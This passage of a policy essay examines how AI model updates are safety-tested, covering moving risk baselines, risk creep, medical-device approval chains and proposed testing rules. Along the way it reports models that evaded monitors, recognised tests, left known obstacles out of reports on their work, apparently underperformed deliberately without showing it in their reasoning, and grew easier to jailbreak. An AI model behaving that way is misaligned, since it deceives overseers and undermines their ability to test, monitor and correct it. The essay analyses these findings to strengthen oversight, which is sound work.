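All the published reports rely on one Wall Street Journal story. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which doesn't name the evaluations, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Without the scores, outsiders can't judge whether the decline was sharp or just enough to miss OpenAI's standard. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a smaller decline. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after a summer of incidents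 involving its agents, so it might have released the same model a year earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Some problems remained after the seven-week delay. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI reported that the new version performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out known obstacles when describing its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI had also found the new version easier to jailbreak and had adjusted its refusals in response. The new version was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. The last finding makes the others harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary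 use.

### Updates that improved safety

Failures attract attention, which makes updates look more dangerous than they are. OpenAI's system cards include many improvements, often alongside small declines in the same model. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares two models with their predecessors, and the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does the same for GPT-5.2 a month later. "Thinking" models reason at length before they answer, and "Instant" models usually reply more quickly. The addendum compares GPT-5.1 Instant mainly with the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant.

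| Update | Better than its predecessor | Worse than its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Resisting jailbreaks | Slightly worse on sexual and violent content, mental health and emotional reliance |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Mental health | Slightly worse on harassment, hate and sexual content; worse on self-harm prompts with images |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Self-harm, mental health, emotional reliance, resisting malicious instructions hidden in tools' output | Resisting jailbreaks; more willing to write sexual text |
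| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Self-harm, mental health, emotional reliance, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, deception in real use | More willing to invent answers about missing images |

Most of these differences were small, and OpenAI judged GPT-5.1's safety comparable to that of its predecessors overall. Results conflicted on emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on difficult test conversations, but better in early trials with real users, with high statistical confidence. Both findings could be right, because the test conversations approximate a worst case and most users' conversations are much milder. OpenAI had by then added tests for mental health and emotional reliance to its usual checks, so it could at least detect small declines of a kind it had no test for when it updated GPT-4o.

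GPT-5.2's near-perfect scores on tests for hidden instructions are weak evidence of how it would handle new attacks, because OpenAI took the tests from the same data it had used in training. Some declines also became public late. In April 2026, more than four months after releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI added a section on whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking. Part of the decline may have come from faulty scoring, but in some cases the model appeared to underperform deliberately without revealing it in its reasoning. An ordinary test of the model's answers would miss this decline, which weakens one of the safeguards developers rely on most.

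GPT-6.1 Terra is perhaps the best example of an update that improved safety. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI found it more likely than its predecessor to stay within the scope of a task and to be honest about its limitations. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI tested the same autumn, got worse on almost exactly these traits. On a set of prompts designed to cause errors, Terra's error rate fell from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort, and by 18 points to 4.3% at maximum effort.

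Larger changes can bring larger safety gains. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the new model was less likely to violate security and safety restrictions, although it could evade monitoring when testers told it to try. Astra was a new generation, so these results show little about minor updates, but a release can sharply improve a safeguard as well as weaken one. All these measurements are OpenAI's own, and the company warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

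### How many updates does this evidence cover?

Nobody has a full list of updates, so nobody can calculate how often one goes wrong. As a rough estimate, nine large developers would have made about 90 updates in two years if each updated its models as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, about five times a year. The updates with a reasonably detailed public comparison or explanation include the GPT-4o and Grok changes, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those nine would be about 10% of the total, or less if the total included every new system prompt.

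Seven of the nine updates are from OpenAI, which publishes more comparisons than most of its competitors, and several are known only because something went wrong, so they aren't a random 10%. Three of the nine led the developer to reverse the change, disable the product or cancel the release, but this doesn't show that a third of all updates are that bad.

GPT-4o's updates are a less biased sample, but a tiny one. If the April 2025 version was one of the five major updates that OpenAI counted, and the only one with a serious fault, the failure rate was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 72%. A developer with hundreds of past updates could narrow that range considerably by comparing each version with the previous one on the same tests. It could also publish the results, including those for updates that caused no trouble.

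## Can small increases and growing use add up to a large risk?

A developer that compares each update only with the version before it can approve a series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. Suppose its rule allows each version to be at most 5% riskier than the last, and ten updates in a row use the full allowance. The tenth update is then about 63% riskier than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although every update passed. If the rule had instead allowed at most 5% more risk than the original, the second update would have failed, because it was about 10% riskier than the original.

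A model that causes harm less often than its predecessor can still cause more harm in total if many more people use it.

### The moving baseline

The 5% is a limit that a developer might not reach. OpenAI's updates to GPT-5 improved some safety scores and worsened others, and changes in both directions partly cancel out over a series of releases. Changes in dangerous abilities are less likely to cancel out, because developers try to make each version more capable than the last.

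A baseline is what a developer compares a new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each model can appear to add little risk while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes a company's own models. If it does, releasing one dangerous model makes the company's next dangerous model look less dangerous.

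The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its 2025 report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, calls the gradual rise "risk creep" and found that members used different baselines. Anthropic measured a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline. Meta asked whether a model made something possible that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares what a novice could do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, small gains count in full towards the threshold, provided OpenAI runs the tests. But another part of the same policy lets OpenAI adjust safeguards after a rival's release, which introduces a moving baseline.

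The Frontier Model Forum raises two reasonable objections to a baseline that never changes: threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a strict company could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. A developer could meet the first objection by updating its baseline for changes outside AI, such as hospitals getting better at detecting a pathogen, but not for the release of another AI model.

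The objection about rivals is harder to answer. Anthropic relied on it in 2026 when it dropped its commitment to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It described a collective action problem, in which the overall risk depends on several companies. That may be a reason for a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back, but the company can still measure risk from a fixed point, publish the result, and explain why it went ahead. Anthropic's Risk Reports allow for this, since they assess both overall and marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

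Williams and colleagues note that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. A comparison with a fixed baseline also measures a difference, so this is not a reason to prefer a moving baseline. For example, researchers can give one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do.

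Comparing each update with the original model, rather than with the previous version, also makes a gradual rise much easier to detect. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to 2% of a set of difficult prompts, and each update raises that rate by a twentieth. A developer would need about 315,000 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise, from 2% to 2.1%, but only about 2,500 to have the same chance of detecting the rise from 2% to about 3.3% between the original and the tenth update. A developer that runs 5,000 prompts on each new version would therefore probably miss the rise at each step, but would probably notice the total rise if it still had the original model to compare.

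### Smaller steps and more developers

A developer can also easily avoid a limit on each release by releasing more often. Under the 5% rule, it couldn't release one update that was 13% riskier than the last version, but it could reach the same level within a year by releasing twelve monthly updates that were each 1% riskier. *Marginal risk is BS* makes this objection and mentions an alternative, a limit on how fast a developer may increase risk over time. The post adds that even this limit would leave a problem when there are many developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

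*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that judging new models against existing ones could lead to exponential growth in risk. It is firmest about models with published weights, and rejects approving a new one by comparing it with the developer's previous one. This is sensible because the developer can't withdraw the earlier models if the total risk turns out to be too high.

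Even a constant risk per release can add up. Nine large developers might make roughly 90 updates in two years. If each update had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 8.6%. But the models use similar technology, so the risks are probably not independent. In the extreme case where either all 90 updates share a catastrophic flaw or none has it, the total chance remains 0.1%.

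A reader of the post gave an example in which an extra developer adds little to the total risk. Each developer has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three. The example fairly corrects the post's original claim about each developer's share of the risk, and the post's author accepted it. But it also shows that marginal risk can be misleading by itself. The third developer could truthfully say that it added less than three percentage points, but that is mainly because the risk was already very high.

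Williams and colleagues compare this kind of defence to a case in which someone works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. That seems right, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death.

### The rate of harm and the amount of use

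The harm to expect from a service is the rate of harm per use multiplied by the number of uses:

H = r × n.

If an update reduces r by 30% but n doubles, H rises by 40%, because 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Growth in use of about 43% cancels the 30% reduction, because 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43.

Whether the update caused the extra harm depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the old model causes one harm in every 10 million conversations and has 10 billion conversations a year, so it causes 1,000 harms a year. The new model's rate is 30% lower, but it has 20 billion conversations a year, so it causes 1,400.

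| Without the update | Harms without it | Harms with it | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the old model stays the same | 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 more |
| Use of the old model doubles anyway | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 fewer |
| The extra conversations take place on a rival model with twice the old model's rate | 3,000 | 1,400 | 1,600 fewer |

Replacing a worse model can therefore reduce total harm, even when the developer's own service causes more harm than before. A developer will prefer the second or third row, so it should have to support its choice with evidence, such as how fast use was growing before the update and which services the new users left.

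It makes sense to judge an update by how much it changes the risk, and the whole service by its total risk. If regulators or developers looked only at updates, nobody would assess growth in use between them. The number of people using a chatbot can double in six months without any change to the model, and the expected number of people it harms may double too.

Some harms grow faster or slower than the number of users. Harm from bad health advice probably grows roughly in proportion, because each new user may ask a health question. But the number of people who want to build a biological weapon won't double because twice as many students use a chatbot for homework. The risk of a model escaping human control probably depends on how many hours models work autonomously with access to tools, which could rise tenfold while the number of users stays the same. Counting only users would therefore exaggerate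 the growth of some risks and miss the growth of others.

Benefits also grow with use. If a chatbot's medical answers help far more people than they harm, doubling its use may be good overall even though the harm doubles. This is a strong argument against treating every increase in total harm as a reason to stop. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because many of the people harmed would never have used the service.

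### Medical devices and chained comparisons

American medical devices offer a long record of what happens when a regulator approves products by comparing them with earlier ones. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to an authorised one, called the predicate. The new device can then become the predicate for another, and so on. Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market this way.

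The chains can be long and rest on little public evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two had been on sale since before 1976, so the FDA's website had no information about their safety or effectiveness. Six had no public summary, although the law required one. The summaries for the other three mentioned some laboratory testing but gave no details and included no clinical data. As with a missing system card, these gaps don't prove that the manufacturers skipped the tests.

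The best-known evidence that such chains can pass on problems is *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study led by Kushal Kadakia of Harvard. US rules allow a manufacturer to use a predicate that has had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, which indicates a high probability of serious injury or death. The study covered the 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. The team could identify the predicates of 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

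Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had been predicates for a total of 265 later devices, and 50 of those 104 had a descendant with a Class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

This is a large relative increase in what may be a small risk. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194 devices, or 0.3%. If a comparable device had a 0.3% risk, 6.4 times that would be about 2%. The risk for devices in other fields could be much higher or lower.

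The study also can't show that the comparison with a recalled device caused the later recall. Some kinds of device are hard to make safely, so both generations might have had recalls under any system of approval. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. Recalls also don't measure injuries. An expert interviewed by RAPS (2023), a society of regulatory professionals, objected that unforeseen circumstances or a later change to a device may lead to a recall, and that nobody can know in advance which predicates will be recalled. This is a good defence of manufacturers whose predicates had no recall at the time, but not of those who chose a device with a known problem. According to FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say*, many of the predicates' recalls were known and unresolved.

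A larger study, led by the health economist Alexander Everhart, found a much smaller effect. Of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, 11% had a Class I or II recall, and having predicates with ongoing recalls raised the relative risk of a recall by 14%. MedTech Dive reports that devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. The two studies counted different recalls and compared different groups, so their estimates of 14% and 6.4 times don't contradict each other. Both found a higher risk, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

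Neither study seems to have measured whether risk rises with each generation, so both are better evidence that faults pass from one device to the next. Everhart's team did find fewer recalls among devices with older predicates. This could be because comparing a new device with a much older one prevents a gradual rise in risk, but older devices may also be simpler, and manufacturers have had more time to learn their faults.

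Defenders of the lighter route can point to the recall record of devices that went through full review. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) studied 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval, a stricter process that requires clinical trials, had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall compared with devices that took the lighter route. This suggests that the FDA is correctly sending many lower-risk devices down the lighter route. It doesn't show that full review makes devices less safe, because premarket approval is for the most dangerous kinds of device.

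More review might also prevent fewer recalls than critics hope. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk devices with full approval. Most observable features of the devices and of the studies behind their approval were not significantly associated with later recalls. The team concluded that monitoring devices in use is critical.

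*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* is the closest match to AI updates because it examined changes to devices that had already passed full review. Each additional modification per year, on average, was associated with a 28% higher risk of any recall and a 32% higher risk of a Class I recall. Frequent changes may have introduced faults, but manufacturers may also have made more changes to devices that already had problems. Software design was the main cause of only 21 of the 193 recalls (11%), so most of this evidence concerns hardware or manufacturing.

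### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI developer can prevent a chain of small increases in risk much more easily than most device makers can. It usually owns the earlier model and can run the same automated tests on both versions in a day, while a device maker may rely on a competitor's product whose test data it has never seen. The EU's rules for AI also allow a model to lose its status as a reference when a problem emerges, whereas the FDA's rules let device makers use predicates that have had Class I recalls.

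In another respect, the device evidence is too reassuring. A slightly modified surgical mesh still does the same job, but an ordinary update may give a general-purpose model new abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A model's resemblance to a safe predecessor is therefore weaker evidence that it is safe. Models also attract more people looking for ways to misuse them than devices do.

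Nobody could repeat Kadakia's study for AI updates, because there is no comparable public register of models, their predecessors and their recalls. The device studies are evidence about chained comparisons, but they don't show how harm grows with use, because they count each product as one case whether ten patients use it or a million.

### Counting exposure in practice

A regulator or developer could account for growing use by limiting a service's total expected harm per year. Other industries set numerical limits, but not always on the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, so the expected number of such failures can still rise if airlines fly more. In the British nuclear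 industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Running a plant for more hours doesn't relax that limit, but building more plants can still raise the national total. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which don't directly account for how many people use a model.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. Developers would describe representative scenarios, separate the harm that would happen without AI from the harm AI adds, and use benchmark scores to estimate the parameters. The result depends on the model's deployment as well as its abilities, so the same model could be acceptable for 50 approved customers and unacceptable for 500 million people. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the harm without AI from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, which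 gives developers a baseline that doesn't change each time they release a model.

The highest acceptable rate of harm per use is the most harm a regulator would accept in a year divided by the number of uses that year. If the limit is 1,000 harms and there are 10 billion conversations, the rate is 1 in 10 million. If use doubles, the acceptable rate falls to 1 in 20 million, and the developer has to improve the model, strengthen its filters or slow the growth in use. A yearly limit could work for harms common enough to measure. For a catastrophe, a limit of a 1-in-1,000 chance per year across 20 billion conversations allows a rate of 5 in 100 trillion, which no amount of testing or trouble-free use could confirm. The developer would have to rely on expert estimates, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

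A limit on total harm would also affect the most popular service first, even if that service were the safest. If the limit forced it to turn people away and they moved to a less safe service, total harm across all services would rise. The limit would therefore have to cover all the large services, or at least account for where users would go.

Stricter testing as use grows is a milder option, because the service can keep growing if its developer has better evidence of safety. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a fault to show that the fault occurs in no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If use doubles and the acceptable total number of faults stays the same, the developer needs about 60,000. Running that many tests is easy if they are automated, but not if each one takes an expert an hour.

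*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from banking rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. It scores each model m as

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m),

where C is the effective computation used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1. A coordinating body would recalculate the score whenever the model's reach changed, even if nobody had updated the model, and models with higher scores would face stricter safety requirements. Very capable models would have a minimum value of R, so that the score couldn't be zero just because a model was in a sandbox.

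This deals well with growth between releases, but the definition of R brings back the moving baseline because it measures a model's reach relative to the most widely deployed one. Suppose the leading service has 500 million users and a smaller one has 100 million, so their R values are 1 and 0.2. If the smaller service doubles its users, its score doubles. If the leader doubles its users, its own score stays the same and the smaller service's score halves, even though the smaller service hasn't changed. Measuring reach in absolute numbers of users or hours of autonomous work would fix this.

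None of these counts works well for a model with published weights, because the developer can't see how many people run it. Tse and colleagues point out that comparing such a model with a baseline at release doesn't establish how much harm it could cause later. The developer would have to test the model on the assumption that it will be widely used from the first day.

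## What rules could decide how much testing a release gets?

Any rule on testing has to sort releases before anyone knows how risky they are. It could require full tests for every release, use a short screen to find the releases that need them, or require an assessment at fixed intervals. It could also scale testing to how many users a model has and which tools it can use, or allow lighter testing only for previews with capped access, monitoring and an end date. Company policies and the EU's rules already include parts of most of these designs. Regulators and developers should probably combine them, because each one misses risks that another would catch.

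### Full tests for every release

If every release needs full tests, the developer no longer decides for itself whether a change matters. If the tests cover the fault, they would catch a small update that takes a model over a danger threshold, or one that causes problems far from the subject of its training. They would have missed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no test for it. This rule also misses changes between releases, such as a new jailbreak or a doubling of users.

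Suppose a rule required 20 business days of testing for every update, and a developer made 20 updates a year. The testing would take 400 business days, which is more than one and a half test teams could do in a year. A large company could afford the staff, though the same few virologists couldn't take part 20 times. The delay may be a bigger problem than the staffing. Every improvement, including fixes, would reach users about four weeks late. The rule would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and developers would be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent.

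A developer could also save up its changes and release them in a few large bundles. That would reduce the number of tests but make faults harder to trace.

### A short screen that triggers full tests

A screen is a set of quick tests that a developer runs on every update. If the results change by more than an agreed amount, the developer runs the full tests. METR's example framework for the EU Code, which METR doesn't present as its ideal, combines light and full tests in roughly this way. It suggests light tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before a model gets new tools. If each update multiplied effective compute by 1.5, every second update would reach a doubling.

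The main danger is a false negative, a risky update that passes the screen. Suppose 2 of every 20 updates are materially riskier than their predecessors, and the screen catches 80% of risky updates. If the misses are independent, the screen has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of catching both and a 36% chance of missing at least one. Over five sets of 20 updates, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If full tests catch only 95% of the risky updates that reach them, the chance that at least one of the two in a set gets through undetected rises from 36% to 42%.

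Misses may well be correlated, because a screen with no test for flattery will miss every update that makes a model more flattering. In the extreme case, the screen either catches both risky updates or misses both, so it fails in only 20% of sets but lets both updates through each time.

A developer can catch more risky updates by leaving a wider safety margin, which means running full tests after a smaller change. In the table's hypothetical example, the screen is a hacking test. On average, harmless updates leave the score unchanged and risky ones raise it by 6 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points for both.

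| Gain that triggers full tests | Risky updates caught | Full tests per 20 updates | Chance of missing at least one of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 80% | 3.8 | 36% |
| 2 points | 91% | 6.4 | 17% |
| 1 point | 95% | 8.6 | 9% |
| Any gain | 98% | 11.0 | 4.5% |

Lowering the trigger from 3.5 points to 2 adds fewer than three full tests and halves the chance of a miss, while lowering it from 1 point to zero adds almost as many tests for a much smaller benefit. Making the screen more precise is more worthwhile than using a very wide margin. If adding tasks to the screen reduced the standard deviation to 2 points, a trigger of 3 points would lead to only about three full tests, with a 13% chance of a miss.

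The right margin depends on how wrong the screen could be. METR's example bases it partly on how much of a model's ability testers may have failed to bring out, and on how much that ability may improve after testing. If users' better prompts had typically raised earlier models' scores by 2 points after release, the developer could lower its trigger by 2 points.

Even a wide margin doesn't help with faults that the screen doesn't measure, so the screen has to test propensities and safeguards as well as abilities, on the whole system that users will get. Developers could game the screen by training on its tasks or by choosing tests whose scores rarely change. An outside body could make gaming harder by keeping some of the tasks secret and replacing them regularly.

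### Assessment at fixed intervals

An assessment every six months would catch gradual changes and growth in use even if no single update triggered a test. Its cost would also be predictable, because a developer would have two rounds a year whether it made 2 updates or 20.

Assessing models at fixed intervals can leave risky updates untested for months. If a risky update arrives at a random point in a six-month interval, users have it for three months on average before the next assessment starts. A developer could also release its riskiest model just after an assessment, or replace it with a more cautious version just before the next one. A regulator could counter these tactics by choosing the dates at random and requiring each assessment to cover every version released since the last one.

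### Testing scaled to users and tools

Under this design, a model needs more testing as more people use it or as it gains tools that let it do more. If each tenfold rise in users required another round, a model that grew from 50 users to 500 million would go through seven rounds. Google would have had to complete several rounds at once when it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users. Most of the cost would fall on the largest services, which can best afford it, and a small company could try out a modest model cheaply.

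A model with few users can still be very dangerous. A rule based only on the number of users would have required little testing of Claude Mythos Preview. Any such rule should therefore set a minimum amount of testing based on what the model can do.

Developers could stay below a step by dividing one model among several products or by reaching people through other companies' apps. To prevent this, a regulator would have to count all use of the underlying model, which is difficult because a developer sees the requests from another company's app but may not know how many people sent them.

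A developer can limit access to some of a model's abilities more than others. In METR's example, a company could verify the identity of customers who want advanced hacking help and send everyone else's hacking requests to a weaker model. Only a few thousand of the service's hundreds of millions of users could then use its most dangerous ability. The developer would have to test whether the routing worked.

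### Lighter testing for capped previews only

A rule could also reserve lighter testing for previews with capped access, monitored use, and an end date. Every other release would get full tests, whatever the developer called it. Developers could still learn from small releases, but ordinary updates would be expensive to test because they aren't previews.

The lighter tests would still have to include capability evaluations. Without them, a developer wouldn't know whether releasing the model to 40 customers was cautious or reckless. The developer could more safely postpone tests for harms that depend on having many users, such as how the model affects people who confide in it.

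A cap on customers can also leave a preview open to too many people. Forty organisations with 50,000 employees each have two million people between them, so the limit should apply to people as well as customers. A developer might also extend the end date or release a nearly identical preview under another name. The rule could prevent this by giving all previews of the same model a single deadline, after which the developer has to complete the full tests or withdraw the model. A malicious employee at an approved company, or someone who stole an account there, could still misuse even a well-run preview.

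### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law offers a way to update a product often without a new review each time. A manufacturer normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

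The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says the changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, and must stay within the device's intended use. For example, the maker of software that reads medical scans might plan to retrain it on new images from the same kind of patient, or to make it work with another brand of scanner.

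Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of a version the FDA has since replaced, describes the tests in more detail. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps its test data separate from its training data. It compares each modified device with both the original and the last modified version, so it can detect both gradual and sudden declines. If a change fails testing and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and leave the change out. Much of this is a recommendation, but an approved plan has legal force, and the FDA warned there that departing from one could lead to seizure of the devices or an injunction.

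Congress also limited the chains of comparison that have caused problems on the 510(k) route. Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that compares a new device with one that has a plan must use the version from before the planned changes. It can use the changed version only if the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

A plan for a chatbot might permit further post-training on new data, changes to the tone of its instructions, and new tools from a short list. It would exclude changing the base model, weakening the filters or publishing the weights. For each permitted change, it would list the required tests and the worst acceptable result, such as a hacking score 3 points above the original model's. Some tests would have to cover topics the change wasn't meant to affect. An update that passed could go out the same day with a notice telling users what had changed, while one that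 failed would need a full assessment or another attempt.

The limit on intended use is the hardest part to copy. Software that reads scans has one job, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. The FDA believes it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would stay safe if its purpose changed. An AI plan would have to limit the model's abilities and behaviour instead, and it would be only as good as the tests for them.

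Someone other than the developer would also have to approve the plan, or it would differ little from today's company policies. In the EU, the AI Office could review and approve plans alongside the reports it already receives, if it had enough staff. Developers would ask for permission to make as many kinds of change as possible. Under the FDA's sensible approach, more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. A plan suits frequent updates much better than a preview of a new flagship model, because the new model has no approved original.

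### Releasing in stages

A developer can also limit the damage from a missed fault by giving an update to a small share of users first. In METR's example, the developer starts with vetted users and gradually expands access based on monitoring, but the example doesn't specify what should make the developer stop. A stopping rule would name a measurement, a limit and the person who must act. The developer would write this rule before the release, when nobody has seen results they want to explain away.

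Suppose a harm occurred in 1 in 10,000 conversations with the old version, and the developer wants to know whether the new one has doubled that rate. In 300,000 conversations, it would expect 30 cases at the old rate and 60 at the doubled rate. If it stops the roll-out at 45 cases, it will catch a doubling about 98% of the time and stop an update that hasn't changed the rate less than 1% of the time. This assumes that cases are independent and that the developer notices all of them. If it notices only one in ten, it needs 3 million conversations to get the same accuracy.

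Popular services could collect this evidence quickly. If a service has 500 million weekly users, 1% of them would produce 300,000 conversations in about ten hours, even if each person had only one conversation a week. A stage should still last longer than that because some harms take weeks to appear.

A stopping rule needs a measurement that the developer hasn't used as a reward in training. The user ratings in OpenAI's GPT-4o trial didn't meet this condition, because OpenAI had used them as a reward. A stopping rule also won't help once a model's weights are published, or with a catastrophe so rare that the first sign of it is the catastrophe itself.

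### Evaluators inside the company

All of these designs depend on facts the developer controls, such as which checkpoint it tested and what else it changed. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing is right. For updates, embedded evaluators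 could see unannounced changes and challenge a company's decision that a gain was too small to matter.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had also started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio is another of Anthropic's evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo's terms provide for six people, four months and two reports, with redactions. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Four months is also short for studying updates, because Apollo would see one or two at the pace of OpenAI's major changes to GPT-4o.

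Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what evaluators see, which risks they study and what they can publish. It also reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and that these two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. Accenture may do careful work, but a favourable report from a business partner is less convincing than one from METR.

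Giving evaluators access to a company also doesn't guarantee useful findings, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This method would suit updates well, because evaluators could check a claim like "this version is no better at hacking than the original" in days. They could hardly check a vague claim like "our process is responsible."

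### Four releases under five designs

| Release | Full tests every time | Short screen | Every six months | Users and tools | Lighter tests for capped previews only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction text for a popular chatbot | Full | Quick tests; full if results change too much | At the next round | Heavy, because of its many users | Full, because it isn't a preview |
| Post-training refresh for hundreds of millions of users | Full | Quick tests; full if results change too much | At the next round | Heavy | Full |
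| New flagship for 40 organisations | Full | Full, if the gain is large | Possibly after release | Light, unless its abilities set a minimum | Lighter, if monitored and time-limited |
| New flagship called "experimental" and free to all | Full | Full, if the gain is large | Possibly after release | Heavy | Full |

The screen gives the most sensible result for the changed instructions. The Grok failure shows that the quick tests should cover the whole system, but a developer would gain little by repeating a long laboratory study on a model whose weights haven't changed. Waiting for the next six-monthly round would be far too slow.

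The post-training refresh is harder because a fault that the screen missed would reach hundreds of millions of people. The developer could combine a wider safety margin with a staged roll-out. If the screen misses 9% of risky updates and the first stage misses a quarter of those, about 2% of risky updates would reach everyone, provided the two checks don't tend to miss the same faults.

Only the flagship released to 40 organisations could get lighter testing under both a user-count rule and the preview rule. Whether lighter testing is safe depends on the model's abilities, so the capability evaluations have to come first under either rule.

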